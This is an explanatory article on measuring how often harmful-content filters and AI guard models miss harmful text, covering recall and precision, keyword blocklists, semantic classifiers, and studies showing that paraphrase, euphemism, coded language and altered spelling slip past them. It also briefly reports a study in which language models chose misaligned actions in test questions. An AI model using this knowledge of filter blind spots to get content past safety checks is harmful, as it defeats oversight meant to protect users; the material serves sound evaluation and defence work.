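# Measuring What Harmful-Content Filters Miss When the Wording Changes

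## What a filter's miss rate is, and how rewording affects it

A content filter is a program that reads text and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. Social networks run filters on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the model's replies. The operator decides what to do with flagged text, such as delete it, add a warning label or send it to a human moderator.

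A lexical filter compares the text with a list of words, phrases or character patterns and flags it when something matches, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A semantic classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score a text by its meaning in context, and the filter flags the text when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blog post that scores 0.74 against a threshold of 0.65 and so counts as potentially harmful. A semantic classifier that checks the input or output of another AI model is called a guard model.

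Filters of either type sometimes flag harmless text, which is a false alarm, or false positive. They also let harmful text through, which is a miss, or false negative.

### The four cells

A hypothetical messaging service carries 100,000 messages in one day, 500 of them harmful. Its filter flags 250 messages, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 (caught) | 300 (missed) | 500 |
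| Harmless | 50 (false alarms) | 99,450 (rightly passed) | 99,500 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures come from dividing one number in this table by another. The miss rate is the share of all harmful items that the filter lets through: 300 of 500, or 60%. Recall is the share it catches, 200 of 500, or 40%, so the miss rate always equals 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 200 of 250, or 80%. The false omission rate is the share of passed items that are harmful, 300 of 99,750, or 0.3%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, 0.5%. (Some platforms count views instead of items; *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) defines prevalence as the share of user experiences exposed to violating content, which gives a widely seen post more weight.)

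Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here it is 99,650 of 100,000, or 99.65%. A program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.5%. The operator could truthfully announce that the filter is right more than 99% of the time and that only 3 in 1,000 delivered messages are harmful, even though the filter misses most harmful messages.

The same thing happens with real text. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million news-site comments, about 100,000 of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall).

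Platforms now publish such figures because the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that eight large networks filed on the EU's common template, for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015, which would be a miss rate of 99.85%. If YouTube computed its accuracy, recall and precision (0.86) over the same set of items, then about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and a filter that never flagged anything would have matched its accuracy almost exactly. That assumption is very uncertain. The EU rules do not specify what platforms should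 compute accuracy from, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, and YouTube's recall for advertisements was 0.9996. The low recall for user content may therefore come from an unusual definition rather than an almost useless filter.

Research papers also use terms inconsistently, especially "false negative rate". Hartmann and colleagues use it in the standard sense, for the miss rate. Wei and colleagues use it for the share of passed items that are harmful, which is the false omission rate. Their ten-keyword filter has a miss rate of 67% but a false omission rate of 4.1%. Readers can tell which rate a paper means by checking whether the denominator is all harmful items or all passed items.

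A filter with a low false omission rate can still miss many harmful items when it passes a lot of content. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example from a court case, in which document search software sets aside 4 million documents unread. Only 2% of them are relevant, but that is 80,000 documents.

### The threshold trade-off

A semantic classifier's miss rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Suppose the messaging service lowers the threshold, and the filter now flags 1,000 messages, 350 of them harmful. Recall rises from 40% to 70%, but precision falls from 80% to 35% because 650 of the flagged messages are harmless. Raising the threshold does the reverse. A lexical filter has no score threshold to adjust, but lengthening or shortening its list has much the same effect.

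Wei and colleagues treat the trade-off between false alarms and misses as a legal choice, since false alarms interfere with freedom of expression and misses expose people to illegal content. A miss rate quoted alone is not very informative, because any filter can bring its miss rate to zero by flagging everything.

Some misses come entirely from where the threshold is set. In a study commissioned by the firm ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 messages written by language models, about half of them harmful. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful messages from harmless ones, but its recommended action, which determined whether a message counted as flagged, missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

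Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of messages that are harmful, which is usually far higher in test sets than in real traffic. For social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), Tuzhykov measured a recall of 92.5% and false alarms on 4.3% of harmless messages. Half the messages in the test set were harmful, and precision was 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of about 18%, so roughly four flags in five would be wrong. An operator with that many false alarms has a strong reason to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

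### Four ways to change the wording

A paraphrase puts the same message in other ordinary words. For example, "Nobody wants you here" becomes "Everyone would have a better time if you stayed at home." The two sentences share no important words, but anyone who knows the language can see that the insult is the same.

A euphemism is a milder or innocent-looking expression that stands for a harsher one, as when "we should beat him up" becomes "someone should teach him a lesson." To understand the second sentence, the reader has to know the idiom and judge from the context that it refers to violence rather than teaching.

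Coded language has a harmful meaning that even fluent readers will miss unless they have learned the group's convention or seen enough of its messages to work it out. Emojis that stand for illegal goods are a mild example. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, some platforms run automated systems to detect emojis used as code for drug sales. Coded language also includes dog whistles, which are phrases that sound unremarkable to the public but carry a second message for a particular audience.

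Altered spelling changes some of a word's characters, as in "stup1d". People still recognise the word easily, but a program that compares exact characters won't match it to "stupid".

These categories have no sharp boundaries. A code becomes a euphemism once the public learns it, and if everyone uses the euphemism, dictionaries may add its harsher meaning.

In all four cases, letting the reworded message through counts as a miss only if the message is still harmful. Whether a message stays harmful after rewording is hard to control, even for people who are trying to. Tuzhykov had language models make small edits to harmful messages to remove every harmful element. In the first batch, another model rated 38 of the 71 edits by Google's Gemini as still harmful, compared with 4 of the 90 by Anthropic's Claude.

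### What rewording does to the numbers

At the invented service's original threshold, the senders of 100 of the 200 caught messages could reword them so that the filter no longer flags them. If nothing else changed, there would still be 500 harmful messages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 250 | 150 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 67% |
| False omission rate | 0.30% | 0.40% |
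| Accuracy | 99.65% | 99.55% |

The miss rate rises by 20 percentage points, while accuracy falls by only a tenth of a point. The number of flags falls by 40%, but it would also fall if people posted less harmful content, so the drop alone doesn't show that the filter is missing more. Precision falls because the filter catches less harmful content but still raises the same 50 false alarms. An operator who responds by raising the threshold will miss even more.

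A filter's overall miss rate is an average over the wordings that harmful messages use, so it changes when the mix of wordings changes. If a filter misses 10% of plainly worded harmful messages and 60% of disguised ones, and a fifth of harmful messages are disguised, its overall miss rate is 20%. If the disguised share grows to half, the miss rate rises to 35% with no change to the filter.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services on several collections of hate speech. Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 20.9% of the hateful items in a collection of mostly explicit comments and 75.4% in a collection of implicit ones, which belittle a group without slurs. Amazon's service missed 8.1% and 51.9%, respectively. The two collections contain different messages rather than two wordings of the same ones, and only the implicit collection is machine-written,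 so some of the gap may have causes other than wording. Tuzhykov found a much smaller gap within one test set, where 6.4% of overt messages and 11.8% of subtle ones were missed.

The wording can also change when nobody is trying to hide anything, as when a worried friend describes a scam in different words from the scammer's. In the same test, the service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of messages in which a third party reported ongoing harm. The service offers settings for such reports, but the main test left them off.

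### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

The invented service flagged 250 messages, so one person could read them all and calculate the precision exactly. The 300 violations it missed are among the 99,750 messages it passed, about one in every 333, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Agarwal and colleagues point out that measuring recall requires finding violations among the items that stayed up.

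Complaints reveal more about false alarms than about misses, because people whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal, and each successful appeal identifies a wrongful removal. But many people never appeal. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter, while successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests some extra wrongful removals, but an outsider still cannot work out the filter's precision, let alone what it missed.

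User reports can reveal misses, much as appeals can reveal wrongly flagged content, but they leave large gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* notes that many harms are under-reported and that some users do not report material they sought out. Two people who communicate in coded language are also unlikely to report each other.

User reports can still set an upper limit on recall. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical platform that removes 1,000,000 items and later confirms, from user reports, 140,000 violations that it had left up. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. This limit holds even if few people report violations, provided that the million includes every violating item removed by any route. The reports don't set a lower limit, because the number of unreported misses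 is unknown.

To estimate a filter's miss rate, someone has to label a random sample that includes items the filter let through. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes such a check on the social network Bluesky, where moderators usually see only posts that users report or software flags. Annotators found 27 harmful posts in a random sample. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%.

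### Confidence intervals

Twenty-seven posts is a small sample, and another random sample of that size might easily have included 4 labelled posts or 9 instead of 6. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If someone repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For 6 out of 27, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a recall between 11% and 41%, and so a miss rate between 59% and 89%. Bluesky's labels were therefore missing most of the harm, but the sample is too small to show whether they missed three-fifths or nearly nine-tenths of it. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many items.

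Intervals are just as important when the count is zero. Tuzhykov saw no false alarms in about 115 harmless English messages about payment fraud, but the 95% interval still extends to 3.2%. At that rate, the invented service would raise about 3,200 false alarms a day on its 99,500 harmless messages.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or for a sample whose wording differs from that of real traffic. Most of Tuzhykov's test messages came from Claude and Gemini, and the service's recall on the harmful ones from Claude was 93.6% (interval 91.4% to 95.3%). In a small control set of English messages from a third model family, Alibaba's Qwen, the service caught 19 of 28 harmful messages, or 67.9% (interval 49.3% to 82.1%).

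## How keyword filters work and what they miss

A lexical filter normalises the text, splits it into words, compares the words with a list, and applies a rule to the matches. Suppose the messaging service's list contains "stupid", "idiot", "kill" and the phrase "beat up".

Normalising removes differences in how the same letters appear. The filter converts capitals to lowercase and strips accents, so "STUPID" and "stúpid" both become "stupid". It may also use a table of substitutions to turn "stup1d" back into "stupid", but this only works for substitutions that someone has put in the table. Normalising also merges some words that should stay distinct, such as the country "US" and the pronoun "us".

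Filters usually split text at spaces and punctuation. This lets them find "idiot" in "idiot!!!" and stops them from finding "kill" in "skills". A stray space in the middle of a word splits it in two, so the filter misses it. Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so filters need a separate program to find the boundaries.

Matching can be strict or loose. A strict match for "idiot" misses "idiotic". Shortening the entry to "idio" and accepting any ending catches "idiotic" and "idiocy", but also "idiom". A strict match for "beat up" misses "beat him up", while a pattern that allows a word in between also catches "the beat picked up". Programmers usually write such patterns as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of character strings. Loose matching can catch changed endings and inserted words, but not a different word with a similar meaning, so "Only a fool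 would say that" passes unless "fool" is also on the list.

In the last step, the filter applies a rule for which matches are enough to flag a message. The rule may require one match, two matches, or one word from each of two groups. A one-match rule works after the most rewording because a single remaining word from the list triggers it, whereas a rule that needs two words fails when either of them changes.

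### A test in a lawsuit archive

The classic measurement of how much word matching misses comes from a lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied an archive of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled for its defence. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the lawsuit as a $237 million case over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The lawyers searched the archive with STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing chosen words, alone or in combinations such as two words in the same sentence. A search has a different purpose from a content filter, but both select texts by matching words, and recall and precision are defined the same way for both, with "relevant" in place of "harmful".

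The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough, meaning the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

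Blair and Maron then calculated recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average recall was 20%, and average precision was 79%. Recall reached the required 75% on one request, and the lowest figure was 2.8%. The lawyers had also said they needed every vital document. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, put average recall for vital documents at 48.2%, with a 95% interval of about 15 points either way. That figure excludes 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents.

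To calculate recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. According to Blair, a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the archive, and a random sample of the whole archive turned up none of the missed ones. The researchers therefore sampled from places where missed documents were likely to be. If the lawyers had accepted the results of a query that required four terms, A, B, C and D, the researchers looked at documents containing A, B and C but not D, then A, B and D but not C, and so on. Four terms give 14 such groups, which don't overlap with each other or with the original results. The researchers also widened the groups with synonyms. They sent random samples from such groups to the lawyers, who graded them without knowing that they were not ordinary search results. The researchers used the share of relevant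 documents in each sample to estimate the share in its group.

The researchers did not count relevant documents outside the groups they sampled, so the 20% is an estimate of the highest that recall could have been. The method is also weakest for the most thoroughly reworded documents, because a document with none of the original terms and none of the synonyms the researchers had thought of fell outside every group.

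The lawyers thought they had found more than three-quarters of the relevant documents when they had found about a fifth. They knew the archive, since they and the paralegals had spent a year selecting the documents for it. Their judgments of relevance were also consistent. When the researchers sent them the same documents again weeks later, they never changed a judgment from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. Mistaking high precision for high recall may not explain their error, because Blair found that they had asked for more searching on several requests where over 75% of the first results were already relevant. Blair's explanation is that people remember the gist of what they have read rather than the exact words they would need for a word search.

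### The wordings that caused the misses

One request was for everything about a particular accident. The query used the word "accident" together with relevant names, but many documents called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without any of the names. Blair and Maron noticed that critics wrote "accident", while people who might be to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". These euphemisms hid the documents from the search, though probably not intentionally. The minutes of one meeting about the accident opened with "We all know why we're here". Other relevant documents were written before the accident, so they could not have mentioned it.

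In another search, the researchers looked through the archive for documents about a single piece of equipment. The lawyers knew it as "trap correction", and its inventor called it the "Roman circle method". It appeared in other documents as the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", and in documents about tests in another city as the "air truck". Finding these names took more than 40 hours, and the researchers stopped only because they ran out of time. For one request, they started with 3 key terms and found 26 more that led to relevant documents, and for another they added 44 to the original 4.

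Some misses happened at earlier steps of the matching. Queries with the correct spelling missed documents that had "guage" for "gauge" or "flatening" for "flattening". A substitution table would have caught these misspellings, but no such table would have found the relevant documents for the request about "steel quantity", which gave numbers of girders, beams and frames without using the phrase.

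STAIRS had a thesaurus that could add synonyms to a query to account for changes in vocabulary. An engineer had spent 18 months building it, at a cost of about $150,000. According to Blair, it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had missed. It linked engineering terms to each other, but the lawyers needed the different ways people had talked about the legal issues.

The searchers could not use broader queries because some single words returned more than 10,000 documents. They narrowed the results by requiring several words at once, but each extra word lost relevant documents. In Blair and Maron's example of a two-word query, the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of the first word, which appears in 70% of relevant documents. For the second word, the figures are 50% and 60%. The chance that the query finds a given relevant document is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about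 13%. With five words and 70% for every figure, the chance is under 3%. This calculation assumes that the words occur independently, so it overstates the loss when words tend to appear together. The lawyers' searches also combined the results of many queries, but queries requiring four or five words were common in the test.

### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepted the measurements but thought they reflected well on STAIRS. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, argued that recall of 20% with precision of about 75% was typical of working systems, and in fact quite good. Users could have more recall if they were willing to read more irrelevant documents. His main example was Medlars, a medical literature service with over 700,000 documents, which human experts had indexed by subject:

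| Type of Medlars search | Recall | Precision | Documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| Medium | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| Broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |

Salton argued that STAIRS had performed about as well as a narrow Medlars search, but that lawyers need broad ones. He also complained that Blair and Maron had recommended human indexing without testing it. He cited a NASA study in which searching the words of titles and abstracts had a recall of 78%, compared with 56% for index terms chosen by people.

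Blair and Maron responded in *Full-text information retrieval* (1990), and Blair defended the study again in 1996. He argued that 20% recall was a best case because the searchers knew the documents, IBM itself used them to demonstrate STAIRS to customers, and the sampling could only overstate recall. He also pointed out that the fewer missed documents evaluators find, the higher the recall they report. This matters for the comparison with Medlars because the information scientist Don Swanson, whom Blair cites, had argued that the Medlars evaluation used a biased method of estimating recall.

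Salton was right about human indexing. Blair acknowledged that the study had not compared the searches with it, and said only that he doubted indexed systems would have done much worse. But neither side denied that the searches had missed most of the relevant documents, or that the lawyers were unaware of this. The two sides were also fairly close on synonyms. Salton's *On the Use of Term Associations in Automatic Information Retrieval* reviewed methods for adding related terms and concluded that none reliably improved results across different subjects.

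More elaborate methods did not necessarily do better than keywords, even two decades later. *CIIR Experiments for TREC Legal 2007* (Turtle and Metzler, 2007) reports that several ways of ranking documents by likely relevance to a legal request all had lower estimated recall and precision than the reference keyword query.

The 20% figure doesn't apply directly to content filters. The lawyers' queries usually required a record to contain several words, whereas a blocklist often flags a text that contains any one of hundreds, which should raise recall. But the average record in the archive was about 10,000 characters long, and a chat message is much shorter, so a listed word has far fewer chances to appear.

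### A blocklist for AI training data

AI researchers still use keyword lists, partly because they take little compute to run over enormous amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI.

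The blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories, and the filter searches each document for them, ignoring capitalisation. Any one of 221 terms is enough to remove a document. These include the names of AI companies and safety organisations, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "large language models". The other 464 terms lead to removal only when a document contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from one of four other categories, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". The two words can be anywhere in the document.

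Tice and colleagues deliberately favoured recall over precision. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the data for pretraining, the main stage of training, and 7.88% for a shorter, later stage. Many of the flagged documents were probably harmless. "Transformer" is on the list as a type of AI model, but the word also means a piece of electrical equipment. The list also includes the safety organisation MIRI, which a filter that ignores capitals can't distinguish from the woman's name Miri. One of the most frequent triggers was "agents" together with "risk", which could also appear in an article about chemical agents.

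Tice and colleagues say the filter captures "nearly all negative portrayals of AI", but the direct evidence for this is weak. They labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AI or other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans, and set out to build a list that caught all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Because they designed the list to catch these documents, the same documents can't serve as an independent test of it. The documents also weren't a random sample. Most of the labelled documents came from web pages containing science-fiction terms, from LessWrong (a forum where people discuss AI risk) and from a collection of AI safety literature, and writing from those sources is unusually likely to contain the terms on the list. Catching all 230 would have been strong evidence if they had been a fresh random sample of such documents, with a 95% interval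 for the miss rate of 0% to 1.6%.

A better test would be to label a random sample of the documents that the filter let through, but Tice and colleagues report no such sample in their description of the filter. Even with a low false omission rate, a filter could miss many documents. For example, if it flags 93,000 of a million documents and a tenth of those are negative portrayals of AI, it has correctly flagged 9,300. If 1 in 500 of the remaining 907,000 documents is also a negative portrayal, the filter has missed about 1,800, and its recall is 84%.

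Some indirect evidence suggests that the filter removed text that mattered. On one set of test questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. This is good evidence that the filtering had an effect, but a filter that caught two-thirds of the negative portrayals might have produced a similar gap. Such misses don't weaken the experiment much, since any portrayals left in the filtered text would probably have made the gap smaller. They would matter more to a developer who relied on the filter to keep such text out. Tice and colleagues call the approach unsuitable for production training, though their reason is its false alarms.

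### What a longer list buys

The obvious response to a missed message is to add its wording to the list. Suppose the messaging service discovers that its filter misses the threat "someone should teach him a lesson". It can add the whole phrase "teach him a lesson", or only the word "lesson". With invented but plausible counts, the results might be:

| List | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
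|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 50 | 40% | 80% |
| With "teach him a lesson" | 204 | 56 | 41% | 78% |
| With "lesson" | 210 | 650 | 42% | 24% |

Adding the phrase barely lowers precision because few people use it innocently, but it catches only four more messages. Adding the single word catches ten more, but also flags hundreds of messages about piano lessons and homework. Blair describes the same difficulty in search, where it is fairly easy to think of words that relevant documents contain, but a useful word must also be absent from most irrelevant ones. Operators normally add the most distinctive words first, so later additions tend to catch fewer harmful messages per false alarm. New euphemisms are a particular problem because most people still use the words in their ordinary sense.

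Some harmful messages contain no distinctive words. "Everyone would have a better time if you stayed at home" is an insult, but every word in it is common in friendly messages, so adding "home" or "stayed" to the list would flag many harmless messages. A rule that required "everyone", "better", "stayed" and "home" together would catch this sentence, but it would also flag "Everyone felt better, so we stayed home". It would still miss "We always have more fun when you're not around", which makes the same point without any of the four words.

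## How semantic classifiers work and what they miss

A semantic classifier can flag "Everyone would have a better time if you stayed at home" even though no word is suspicious on its own. Whether it does depends on how it turns the sentence into numbers and on the examples it learned from.

### From text to score

The classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. At this stage "lesson" has the same vector in every message. A series of layers then adjusts each token's vector according to the other tokens in the text. By the last layer, "lesson" has one vector in "his piano lesson" and another in "someone should teach him a lesson". The classifier then combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, usually hundreds of numbers long.

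The classifier multiplies each number in that vector by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. It converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a classifier uses vectors of two numbers, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −2.5. A plainly worded threat with the vector (2.0, 1.0) has a z of 1.0 and a score of 0.73, so a filter with a threshold of 0.65 flags it. A softer version with the vector (1.2, 1.0) has a z of −0.2 and a score of 0.45, so the filter misses it.

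The weights and vectors come from training. A program scores labelled examples, compares each score with its label, and slightly changes these values to bring the scores closer to the labels.

### Three designs

Some semantic classifiers are fine-tuned encoders, which are language models that produce vectors rather than text. Developers train an encoder on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Those labels are the model's only source for the operator's policy, so changing the policy means relabelling the examples and retraining the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective used models of this type.

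Most guard models are built on a language model, which generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how several of them classify text. Google's ShieldGemma reads a message together with a written policy and assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether the message breaks the policy. Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two, so probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a score of 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe verdict and names one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, answers yes or no to whether a request is harmful, without naming a category.

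An operator can also give a general language model a written policy and a message, and ask whether the message breaks the policy. Changing the policy then takes only an edit to the prompt, but the model costs more to run. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) paid about $1.18 per 1,000 short texts for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At that rate, the invented messaging service would pay $118 a day. Jev, a hosted model that only chooses among fixed answers, cost about 3 cents per 1,000 texts.

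### How classifiers come to rely on particular words

Training rewards a classifier for using whatever predicts the labels. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training messages, half of them harmful, and overt insults appear in 450 of the harmful messages and 5 of the harmless ones. A classifier that only looked for overt insults would be right about 945 messages, or 94.5%. The main pressure to learn anything else would come from the 50 harmful messages it missed, which are 5% of the data. This classifier would miss 10% of the harmful messages in new data from the same source, but all of them in a test set where the harmful messages contain no overt insults.

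Classifiers can also learn to use the names of groups as shortcuts. HateXplain is a research collection of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of its sentences containing a neutral term for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech", rising to 97% for terms referring to Muslims. A classifier trained on these posts is likely to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate. It will tend to flag harmless posts that mention Muslims and miss attacks that never name them.

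Such shortcuts may fail on text from other sources. Paschalides and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, separately on each of three hate speech collections. They measured macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. DistilBERT scored 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from the collection it had trained on. A version trained on social media comments scored 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate speech filters. The collections also define hate differently, so shortcuts may explain only part of the drop.

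### Insults with no abusive words

In *Euphemistic Abuse*, Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on insults that contain no abusive words. They gave crowdworkers 97 plain insults, such as "You are boring", and asked them to reword these without abusive words, as in "You inspire me to fall asleep". Five other people, who hadn't seen the original insult, then judged whether each new sentence was abusive.

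To get harmless sentences that looked similar, the researchers also cut the abusive sentences down to fragments and had other workers complete them harmlessly. For example, they cut "I am glad we can only meet as often as we do" to "I am glad we can", which became "I am glad we can spend time together". In all, more than 600 workers wrote 10,538 sentences. After removing near-duplicates and unsuitable sentences, the researchers kept 640 abusive and 1,157 harmless ones.

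The study reports precision and recall averaged over the abusive and harmless sentences, but those averages imply roughly how many abusive sentences each method caught:

| Method | Abusive sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Encoder trained on explicit abuse | 2% |
| Perspective | 5% |
| Encoder trained on this collection | 32% |
| The same, with help from GPT-3 | 49% |
| One human annotator | 66% |

The human figure comes from comparing one annotator with the majority of five. Annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence was abusive, so a perfect score was not realistic. But Perspective missed about 95% of the sentences that most annotators found abusive. A list of known idioms would not have helped much, because only 4.4% of the abusive sentences used an established derogatory idiom.

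GPT-3, a language model from 2020, helped the encoder by continuing each sentence 100 times. Some continuations stated the insult openly. After "You are a master of doom and gloom", for example, GPT-3 called the person a whiner. The encoder could then use these plain words.

When Wiegand and colleagues replaced the harmless sentences in their collection with ordinary harmless tweets, the F1 score of the encoder trained on the collection rose from 64.5% to 95.7%. The abusive sentences were the same, but invented sentences are easy to tell from tweets. A test with unsuitable harmless examples can therefore make a classifier appear to understand euphemisms when it doesn't.

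### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger test, sending more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their texts came from four collections, each about half hateful and half harmless. Civil Comments contains long, mostly explicit comments and HateXplain short, explicit posts. SBIC contains stereotypes and implied insults written by people, and ToxiGen contains implicit hate, much of it machine-written. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the share of harmless texts that the service flagged:

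| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | about 54% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

The study lists OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, which is probably a mistake. Half the texts are hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer), an earlier version of the study, gives 56.0%.

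Every service missed a larger share of hate in both implicit collections than in either explicit one. People wrote the texts in SBIC, one of the implicit collections, so machine-written text can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for Amazon on Civil Comments to 59.8% for Microsoft on ToxiGen, where guessing would give 50%. Amazon and OpenAI did best overall. Google had low miss rates mostly because it flagged so much.

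The Civil Comments results may overstate how well the classifiers perform. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published that collection, and the earlier paper suggests that Amazon may have trained on it too.

Hartmann and colleagues compared target groups by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on the threshold. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number from the whole collection. On ToxiGen, the results were:

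| Target group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Female | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latinx | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslim | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

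These figures are not miss rates. The study describes miss rates by group only in words. It reports that most services often missed hate against disabled people, and that hate against Asian and Latinx people was also more likely to be missed, especially by Microsoft. A service can also have a low miss rate for a group without being able to tell hateful texts about it from harmless ones. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless, and its AUC for that group was 49%.

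### Which words moved the scores

To test the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group named in a sentence. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Across many sentences, replacing "straight" with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latinx people often scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few examples of hate against Latinx people, which would also help explain why the services missed such hate.

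They then used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words in a text and estimates how much each word raised or lowered the score. Applying it to the services' mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen took over a million of the queries. Identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" often caused false alarms. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words were identity terms. In harmful texts that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often lowered the score.

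Two of the researchers read 1,086 missed texts and assigned a cause to each. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% were implicit hate and 15% to 22% resembled neutral description. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target group by an unfamiliar name. Altered spelling accounted for at most 3%. They thought 7% to 12% weren't hateful, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. Their judgments are fairly rough, since the two agreed only moderately when they coded the same texts separately.

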